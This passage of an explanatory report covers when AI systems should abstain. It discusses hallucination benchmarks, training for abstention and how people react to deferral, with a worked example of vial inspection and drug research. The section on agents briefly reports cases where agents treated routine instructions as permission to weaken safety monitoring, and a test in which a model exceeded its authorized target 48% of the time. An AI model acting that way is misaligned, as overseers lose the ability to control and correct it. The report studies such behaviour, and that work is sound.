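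On the SimpleQA results, a target of 0.5 would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. A target of 0.75 would give them −56 and −201. Both models would score worse than a program that always abstained, although the comparison is a little unfair because the models were given no information about the penalties.

### Would better scoring be enough?

Telling a model when to abstain may not work, because models often guess even when instructed not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A stated confidence target can change a model's behavior only if the model has learned to act on such targets and can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time when its internal confidence is 90% can lose points by following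 such a target. New scoring would have to influence training before it could help, which is how Kalai and colleagues expect it to work.

It is also unclear how much public tests are to blame. Developers choose their own training rewards and can penalize wrong answers even though leaderboards count only right ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model with the 4% rate, shows that a developer can produce a model that seldom guesses despite the existing incentives. Customers may influence developers as much as leaderboards do, since they may leave a chatbot that often declines to answer for one that sounds confident.

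Choosing the target is also difficult because it depends on the use. A laboratory that can check an answer in a minute might accept 0.5, while a factory deciding whether to release a batch might require 0.99, which carries a 99-point penalty for a wrong answer. Models could rank differently at the two levels, so a single public score cannot serve both uses. The scheme is also better suited to questions with one short answer than to long reports. A ten-page report may contain forty claims, some of them partly right, and a single "I don't know" would be a poor response to most requests for such reports.

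Kalai and colleagues' narrower point holds up well against these objections. A test that gives errors and abstentions the same score cannot distinguish a model that abstains when unsure from one that guesses, and selecting models by that test favors the one that guesses.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that separates errors from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. The models have no search tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

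A second language model sorts each reply into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and withheld answers, the two main measures are

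$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}\qquad\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. That is a lenient standard for a high-stakes decision, since it rewards answering even with a 49% chance of being wrong.

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and rewrote others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores fell by an average of 2 points. On its methodology page, the company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

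The newest figures from Artificial Analysis show that hallucination rates differ widely between developers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks the new Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and net score.

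How often a user would receive a wrong answer depends on both these rates and the model's accuracy. In the table, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.2 are calculated from their published net scores, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two. The last column leaves out partially correct answers and is approximately the selective risk.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions answered |
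|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more of the questions correctly, which leaves fewer for it to guess at. Argon is by far the safest of the four when nobody will check the answer. A laboratory that can easily verify answers might prefer Fable 5.2, which gives 31 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per hundred questions than Argon.

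The company has also put abstention into its main ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. This combination can lower a strong model's score when the model learns more. Out of a hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 unanswered or partly answered. If it learned the answer to one of those 9, its accuracy would rise by a point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its 12 errors would then be out of 20 questions it did not get right, instead of 21, which would raise the hallucination rate and subtract 0.14. The index would fall by 0.04. The net score does not have this flaw.

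### How a model can know little and seldom guess

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones.

Some very small models have among the lowest hallucination rates. On the current leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. OpenAI explains why this can happen with the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can say so, but a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough, which is harder.

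The hallucination rate can be misleading, as the 2025 results show. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 16% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort was right on 39% and had a rate of 81%. Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about 58% of the time, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.

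Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may help decide when to look something up. Haiku's abstentions are valuable for that purpose, but someone would still have to check its answers.

Reliability also varies by field, and models from three different companies led in the six subject areas in 2025.

### Questions that have no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a right answer that an expert could supply. In practice, people also ask questions that nobody could answer as stated. For instance, a manager may say that a line fills 100 vials a minute and ask how many it fills in a shift, without saying how long the shift is.

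Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises, outdated facts or no objective answer. Some questions were ordinary mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had removed a necessary fact. A model passed if it recognized the issue, for example by asking for the missing fact.

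Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually improves accuracy. Models given longer to reason solved more of the answerable problems but abstained less on the unanswerable ones. Sometimes they invented the missing fact and solved the resulting problem. In other cases the doubt appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only the answer would have had no warning.

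The rewards used in reasoning training are a likely explanation. Developers often train these models on problems with known answers and reward them only for reaching those answers, so a model gets no reward for replying that a problem can't be solved. Kalai and colleagues criticize tests for creating the same incentive.

A carefully worded instruction to abstain where appropriate improved the results but did not close the gap. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may be different now. On the newest AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, which hints that the effect persists. However, this is only one model, and all the questions on that benchmark had answers.

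### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or abstains. They traced how the model's internal *features* affect one another. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as a sport or a person's name.

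Researchers found a group of features in a language model that represented being unable to answer and were active by default when a user asked a question. A second group responded to familiar names and suppressed the first. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activated the second group, and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the first group stayed active and the model said it didn't know.

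They then changed the features directly, which gives stronger evidence than observing them. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model stopped abstaining and said that he plays chess.

This arrangement can fail when a model recognizes a name but does not know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attribute the error to his name being familiar enough to turn off the default, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. The same could happen if someone asked an obscure question about a well-known drug, such as its storage temperature. A person checking a model's answers should therefore be especially suspicious of rare details about famous subjects.

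The study covers one older model and a handful of questions, and the researchers say their methods gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It still suggests that some models already contain a signal for abstaining, and that they fail to abstain partly because something overrides that signal.

### Training models to abstain

The simplest training method starts by asking the model questions with known answers. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues then trained the model to express certainty on the questions it had answered correctly and uncertainty on the rest. The models also learned to express uncertainty on kinds of questions that were not in the training set.

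Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, can penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral. On four sets of factual questions, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers.

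A fixed reward also fixes the confidence at which the model abstains, and users who need a stricter standard can't change it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by training the model to state a confidence with each answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$y-(s-y)^2$$

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives its confidence as 100%, the average penalty from the second term is 0.40. If it gives 60%, the average penalty is 0.24, the lowest possible. The model therefore scores best when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, and each user can apply a different threshold to that confidence. Damani and colleagues found that training this way improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

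Any training that encourages abstention can also make a model withhold answers it would have got right. In the invented example below, a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of questions answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 34% | 100% | 32 |
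| Abstain on the 40 hard questions | 54 | 6 | 40 | 10% | 13% | 48 |
| Also abstain on half of the others | 27 | 3 | 70 | 10% | 4% | 24 |

The second policy gives up 12 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones. The third gives up another 27 right answers to avoid 3 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than nine times as bad as a lost answer. Selective risk is the same for both policies, and the hallucination rate improves under the third, so only the net score shows the harm done by the needless refusals. A developer who trains a model to abstain should therefore report both how many right answers the training removed and how many errors it prevented.

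### When an agent should stop and ask

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by searching files, running programs and sending messages. At each step, it has to decide whether it has enough information to continue. Suppose a manager tells an agent to remove duplicate batch records, and it finds two with the same batch number but different test results. One may be a copy with a typing error or a record of a retest. If the agent guesses instead of taking a minute of the manager's time to ask, it may delete the only evidence of a failed test, and every later step will rely on the incomplete record.

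In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used records of real use to measure how often its programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification. The agent did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to let the user choose between possible approaches.

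Asking more questions on harder tasks is desirable, but how often an agent asks does not show whether it asked at the right moments. It may have asked about a trivial choice and then guessed at an important one. To find out, researchers would need to examine the steps where the agent did not ask and count how many led to errors that a question would have prevented.

Many tests of agents forbid questions, so an agent can do very well on them without having learned when to ask. AA-Briefcase, which carries the joint-highest weight in Artificial Analysis' index, sets agents office tasks from projects lasting several weeks. Under its instructions, the agent cannot interact with the user and should list its assumptions when it finishes. It can give up if a task is impossible, but not if it is merely difficult. Giving up is still a useful option in some settings. For example, the mathematics agent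 Aletheia can report that it has failed to solve a problem.

Agents can also be mistaken about what they are allowed to do. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Such an agent may be sure how to do this, so a rule that makes it ask only when its confidence is low would not stop it.

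Developers have begun to test separately whether models stay within the limits set for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is authorized to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AutomationBench-AA, which sets agents tasks in simulated business software, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks any of the task's restrictions, no matter how much of the work it completes.

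A factory can apply the same principle without relying on the agent's judgment. It can let the agent read and copy batch records but have the software require a person's approval for every deletion.

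## What do people do when the system stays silent?

The cost calculation for the vials used a fixed miss rate of 5% for the inspector, whatever the camera system did. Most abstention policies rest on a similar assumption, that a person who gets no answer from a system decides as they would have without it. Researchers often estimate a policy's benefit by combining a model's outputs with past decisions that people made without the model. CoDoC's results came from such records.

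An abstention also gives people information. An inspector who learns that a camera could not classify a vial may examine it more carefully, or may examine it less carefully on the assumption that the camera would have detected a serious crack. Experiments have found signs of both reactions.

### Clinicians and a missing prediction

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these diseases, or none. For each patient, the clinicians rated how likely each disease was and chose treatments.

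Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored each disease from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the words "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. The researchers picked those 28 scores by hand out of 135, and the model was right on only about 10% of them. Picking the scores by hand let the researchers study people's reactions separately from how well a real system detects its own errors.

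The table covers only those 28 predictions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Unreliable prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Diagnosed a disease the patient did not have | 27% (14–45) | 43% (26–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Missed a disease the patient had | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |

Accuracy fell from 66% to 56% and false diagnoses rose from 27% to 43%. Both changes are statistically significant; the intervals overlap, but the tests accounted for differences between individual clinicians and patients. When the predictions were withheld, accuracy was 64%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the unaided level.

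Judged by accuracy alone, the usual assumption holds, but the types of error changed. Clinicians who saw the message missed 18% more diagnoses than clinicians without AI (46% against 39%), although chance could explain that difference. They also missed 35% more treatments (42% against 31%), a statistically significant increase. They gave unnecessary treatments about as often as clinicians without AI (40% against 38%), so the increase in missed treatments came with no reduction in unnecessary ones.

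Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had to answer a question beforehand to show they knew it didn't mean that. The diseases that still had scores may also have come to mind more easily. Or the message may have made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). But the first two explanations better fit the pattern of more missed diseases and slightly fewer false diagnoses, which analytical thinking alone would not obviously produce.

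In most of life, people can reasonably take silence as good news, since a silent smoke alarm usually means there is no fire. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Withholding a bad prediction prevents errors of commission but may encourage errors of omission.

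Every clinician in the study judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones. The study was also an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

Abstaining still gave the highest overall diagnostic accuracy of the three policies. On the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw and the model mostly got right, accuracy rose from 80% without AI to about 85%. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the unreliable ones withheld. A hospital would have to decide whether that gain justifies more missed treatments.

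A factory that uses the cost formulas should therefore measure the inspector's miss rate on vials that arrive with the camera's message. If the message raised the miss rate by 35%, from 5% to 6.75%, scrapping a vial would be cheaper than reviewing it above a defect probability of 0.022, down from 0.029.

### How to word an abstention

An earlier experiment found that telling people that an AI system has deferred can make them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, and its best guess was wrong on half of them. Each participant saw some photographs with no message, some with a note that the system had deferred, some with the system's prediction, and some with both.

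People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note about deferral. The researchers think the note may have made people concentrate harder, but they did not test this. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7.

The harm was larger because people and the model tended to do poorly on the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could correct few answers. On the photographs it got wrong, people were close to guessing and were easier to mislead.

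These results favor telling the reviewer that the system has deferred and hiding its tentative answer. However, Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other data or more expert reviewers, and Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw such a message and still missed more treatments. It may matter that the note on a photograph covered the whole question, while the clinicians saw scores for some diseases but none for another. In that case, it might help to state that the system has not assessed the disease and to require a separate verdict on it from the clinician. Neither study tested such wording. The wording would be of practical use in systems like the one in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026), which studies a second model that hides a medical system's doubtful predictions.

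Abstaining on some cases can also change how people treat the system's other answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time, while the other used a system that sometimes withheld it at random. The advice was equally good in both groups, so any difference came from how people reacted to the policy.

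When the system sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts were more willing to accept the advice it did give, while others tended to be less willing. The study attributes this to the effort of comparing advice with one's own opinion. Self-described experts accepted less advice as the session went on, even though the advice was always sound, and abstention slowed that decline. A system that abstains may therefore suit an experienced inspector better than a new one, although the "experts" in the study were only people who rated their own expertise highly.

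Withholding advice can also lead people to neglect good advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, 2026), delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

### When the system answers anyway

The alternative to an imperfect abstention is often a confident wrong answer, which can stop people from abstaining themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

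People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added payment for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. The percentages below are shares of all questions.

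| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so besides filling gaps in their knowledge, the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone.

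The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a similar effect in an event-planning task, where people randomly assigned to see AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

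Payment helped somewhat. It led people to consult the AI less often when they had a choice. It also made people with AI access more accurate in all three experiments and led them to decline more questions in the last two. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this. The two acted largely independently, and AI access had a much larger effect.

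Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only with a better than even chance of being right. In the last experiment, people with AI and payment got about 14 questions right and 79 wrong out of every hundred, a net score of −65. Those without AI scored −7, and someone who declined every question would have scored zero. People who had AI in the second experiment were about 74% confident on average, so answering made sense by their own estimate. The AI's advice had distorted that estimate, so the penalty could not work properly.

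The experiments do not show that access to AI makes people worse off in general. If advice is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" and follow it will get more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is mostly correct. Their experiments compared wrong advice with no AI, so they do not show how people would react to an AI that abstained on the same questions. The stakes were also small, at 10 cents a question.

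Studies of doctors show that expertise only partly protects against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few products that a hospital would buy should be wrong that often, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, but its results can't be used to predict how many mistakes radiologists would make in practice.

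### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

Deferral sends reviewers the difficult cases, and people are more likely to follow a machine when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A reviewer's usual record is also a poor guide to how well they will do on these cases. In the Serengeti project, individual volunteers agreed with the consensus on about 96% of all photographs. In Bondi and colleagues' study, participants were right on about 60% of the deferred photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the two groups were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the model got wrong.

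A person who is asked for help can still be wrong, as when a remote agent gave the wrong answer to a driverless car's question. An approval also doesn't prove that anyone checked the output. The quality team, for example, approved every one of an AI tool's deviation grades. Reviewers are likely to approve outputs without checking them when nearly all look reasonable and the reviewers seldom find out which ones were wrong.

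The effort of reviewing can also make people stop engaging with a system. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists in two of three departments found AI recommendations so burdensome that they left them out of their final judgments. They also cite evidence that large numbers of alerts make clinicians accept fewer of them. Deferral should reduce this burden by giving reviewers fewer cases, but it also removes the easy cases that give them some relief. None of these studies followed reviewers who spent months seeing only deferred cases, so the net effect on fatigue is unknown.

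The evidence on loss of skill is also indirect. In randomized experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension, people who had received AI help performed worse and gave up sooner when they later worked alone. Reviewers of deferred cases, by contrast, still make decisions without help, but they risk losing touch with ordinary cases. An inspector who sees only doubtful vials may gradually forget how much harmless scratching is normal.

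A factory can watch for these problems by adding unmarked vials to the inspector's tray, some sound and some cracked, that it has already examined. It could then measure the inspector's miss rate under working conditions, including any effect of fatigue or of the camera's message. The extra vials would also give the inspector practice on ordinary cases, though each would take as much work to review as any other vial.

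### Should a better system replace the expert's judgment?

A related dispute is about what an expert should do when the system answers instead of abstaining, and has a better record than the expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out two positions. Under *preemptionism*, the system's answer should replace the expert's own reasons. Under the *total evidence* view, the expert should treat the answer as one reason among others, though perhaps a weighty one.

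The best argument for replacement is the system's track record. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90% of vials as sound or defective, an inspector correctly classifies 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 vials, they will disagree on 26, with the system right on 18 of those and the inspector on 8. If the inspector always follows the system, 90 verdicts will be right. If the inspector sides with the system in only half of the disagreements, 85 will be right. Giving weight to a less reliable opinion lowers accuracy unless the inspector can tell which disagreements the system has wrong.

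People seem to be poor at judging when an adviser knows better than they do. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research in which people gave their own judgment too much weight even when they knew how good they and their adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible results when the adviser was most skilled. They might accept that an adviser usually knew more, but not that the adviser knew more in the case in front of them.

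*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians that found something similar. Physicians who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians gained little from access to the model, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. Models have improved greatly since then, which strengthens the argument for replacing physicians on written cases like these.

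The argument against replacement is that an inspector may have evidence the system lacks, such as knowing that a supplier changed its glass yesterday. Suppose the inspector uses this knowledge to overrule the system on 6 of the 26 disagreements and is right on 5 of them. The number of correct verdicts rises from 90 to 94. If the inspector were right on only 2 of the 6, it would fall to 88. Overruling the system increases the number of correct verdicts when the expert is right in more than half of the cases they overrule.

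Lange argues that AI makes the known problems with replacement worse. Because a system performs well on average, users may assume that its output already reflects their own evidence. It also shows little of the hesitation or inconsistency that can reveal a human expert's mistakes, and users can misread the signs of reliability it does show. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis also gives up their own reasons without getting new ones.

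Lange therefore proposes that people defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system probably did not consider.

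This rule is closer to replacement than its name suggests, because the user defers in all but these four situations. The two sides mainly disagree about how well people can recognize an exception. The last condition is the easiest to misuse, since people who overrate their own judgment will often believe they know something the system missed. A factory could limit this by asking inspectors to name the specific evidence, such as the new glass, before they overrule the camera.

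Lange also expects the total evidence view to protect experts' skills, because experts have to keep thinking to notice exceptions. The paper offers no measurements to support this, but the argument is stronger when a system sometimes abstains, because someone must then be able to decide without it. An inspector who has only copied the camera's results for a year may no longer be able to do that.

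A factory can find out which policy works better for its own vials without settling the philosophical question. It can let the camera's verdicts stand while the inspector judges a random sample of the same vials before seeing those verdicts. A more thorough test can then show who was right each time they disagreed, and whether the inspector could have picked out the camera's errors in advance.

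## How do these policies fit scientific research?

The vial factory can use the same thresholds for every vial, but a research project needs different ones at different stages because a wrong idea usually does more harm the further it gets through the project.

Suppose a model suggests that an existing drug blocks a certain enzyme, and a true lead of this kind is worth $200,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A test-tube assay costs $1,000. Leaving later costs aside, the assay is worth running if the suggestion has more than a 0.5% chance of being right. A mouse study costs $50,000, so it needs a 25% chance. If the laboratory publishes the result and it is false, other groups may waste $500,000 building on it. With p as the chance that the result is true, publishing is better than dropping the idea only if

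$$200{,}000\,p > 500{,}000\,(1-p) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; p > 0.71$$

A false lead does little harm early in research because the next step is a test that will probably expose it. After publication, no such test is scheduled, and readers may treat the result as settled.

A laboratory that applied the publication threshold at the first stage would make almost no discoveries, because it would drop nearly every lead before running the cheap test. The table lists a suggested policy for each stage.

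| Stage | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of silence | Who can check | Fitting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading literature | Hours spent following a false claim | An overlooked paper | The researcher, by opening the source | Answer freely and show the supporting passage; abstain if there is none |
| Choosing hypotheses | One cheap test | A discovery that nobody looks for | The test itself | Set a low threshold and test some unfamiliar ideas |
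| Simulating | Computing time, or a misleading result | One slow calculation | A more accurate calculation | Defer automatically on unfamiliar inputs |
| Running experiments | Materials, machine time, perhaps an accident | Idle equipment | A repeat measurement or a specialist | Act alone on safe, repeatable steps; escalate the rest |
| Claiming a result | Other people's work and the laboratory's reputation | A later publication | Independent experts or a proof checker | Hold the claim until someone independent has checked it |

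### Reading the literature

Some researchers already follow a rough version of this policy. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they used AI tools to find papers, summarize them and develop research questions. Ten valued the tools for support tasks such as organizing papers, and ten limited them to low-stakes work such as getting an overview of a field. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, often more than once.

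Seven of the 15 researchers noticed that the AI tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed. One had stopped using AI tools because they always produced an answer, even an irrelevant one. A tool that sometimes abstained might have been more useful to that researcher.

All 15 participants also relied on signs of credibility, such as knowing an author's earlier work. These signs help readers judge a paper, but they don't show whether the AI summarized it correctly, and newcomers to a field know few authors. Eleven participants were doctoral students, and each session lasted only 60 to 90 minutes. The study is good evidence that these habits exist, but it did not measure how many errors they catch.

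A system could do some of this checking itself by comparing each claim with the evidence and abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tests such a system with six language models. The language model splits a claim into conditions, such as those about the population, treatment and outcome. A second model scores how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system labels a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every critical condition, and as refuted if the evidence contradicts any of them.

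The researchers used two datasets. SciFact contains scientific claims with selected evidence, and PubMedQA contains medical questions to answer from a paper's abstract. The table gives error rates for two of the six models, counting only the cases the system decided. The first column of figures is calculated from the published accuracy.

| Test and model | Deciding every case | Deciding 90% | Deciding 80% |
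|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Flan-T5 | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

The paper concludes that abstaining greatly reduces errors at moderate coverage. When models abstained on the tenth or fifth of questions they were least confident about, its figures support that conclusion only for SciFact, where about half the remaining answers were still wrong. On PubMedQA, all six models had a higher error rate at either level of abstention than when they answered everything.

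The confidence score may be part of the reason, because it depends only on the critical condition with the clearest evidence. For the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure in children, an abstract might show clearly that the drug lowers blood pressure but never mention children. The score would be high even though the evidence leaves the claim unsettled.

The SciFact result also doesn't show whether abstaining helps to separate true claims from false ones. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to "not enough information" for every claim and scored 100%, so every claim in the test must have had that label. The test therefore measured only how often the system reached a verdict that the evidence didn't justify, which was about 60% of the time.

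The paper sets no penalty for abstaining, so under Chow's rule a system should answer only when it is certain. A literature tool needs some penalty for abstaining, such as the ten minutes a researcher would spend reading the source article instead.

### Choosing which compounds to test

Drug companies use models to predict from a compound's structure whether it will, for instance, bind to a protein involved in a disease. Chemists call the range of compounds for which they trust such a model its *applicability domain*. A common way to draw the boundary is *leverage*, which measures how far a compound lies from the center of the training data. For a model that uses a single property x, such as molecular weight, and has n training compounds, the leverage of a new compound is

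$$h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Suppose the model learned from 100 compounds with an average weight of 350 and a standard deviation of 50. A new compound that weighs 400 has a leverage of 0.02, and one that weighs 600 has a leverage of 0.26. A common cutoff is three times the average leverage of the training compounds, which makes the cutoff 0.06 here. Chemists would therefore accept the model's prediction for the first compound but not for the second. Real models use many properties, not just weight. Chemists can also use ensembles or conformal prediction to decide when to abstain.

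The model can still be wrong about a compound inside the domain, because a small change in structure sometimes changes binding a great deal. Leverage measures only unfamiliarity, so it misses errors on familiar inputs, as do the tests for unfamiliar vials.

Suppose a company screens 1,000 compounds, 700 inside the model's domain and 300 outside, and the model is wrong about 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. (These figures are invented.) If the model decides every case, its error rate is 16%. If it abstains outside the domain, coverage falls to 70% and selective risk, the error rate on the cases it decides, falls to 10%.

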